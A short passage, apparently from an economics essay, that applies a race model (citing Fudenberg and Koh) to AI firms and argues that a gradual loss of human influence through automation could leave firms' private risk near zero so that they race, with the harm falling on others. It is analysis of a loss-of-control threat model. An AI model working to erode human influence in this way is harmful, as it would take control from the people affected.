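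This is the firms' private discount rate, so a government could not change it by lowering δ in a cost-benefit manual. The disaster in the model is also sudden and ruins the firms. A gradual loss of human influence might leave their profits unchanged or even increase them, since companies could gain from every job and decision they automated. Their own risk in the model would then be close to zero, and they would race. As with emissions, the harm would fall mostly on other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account. For a slow loss of influence, a government would probably have to make them do so while it still had the power and a reason to use it.
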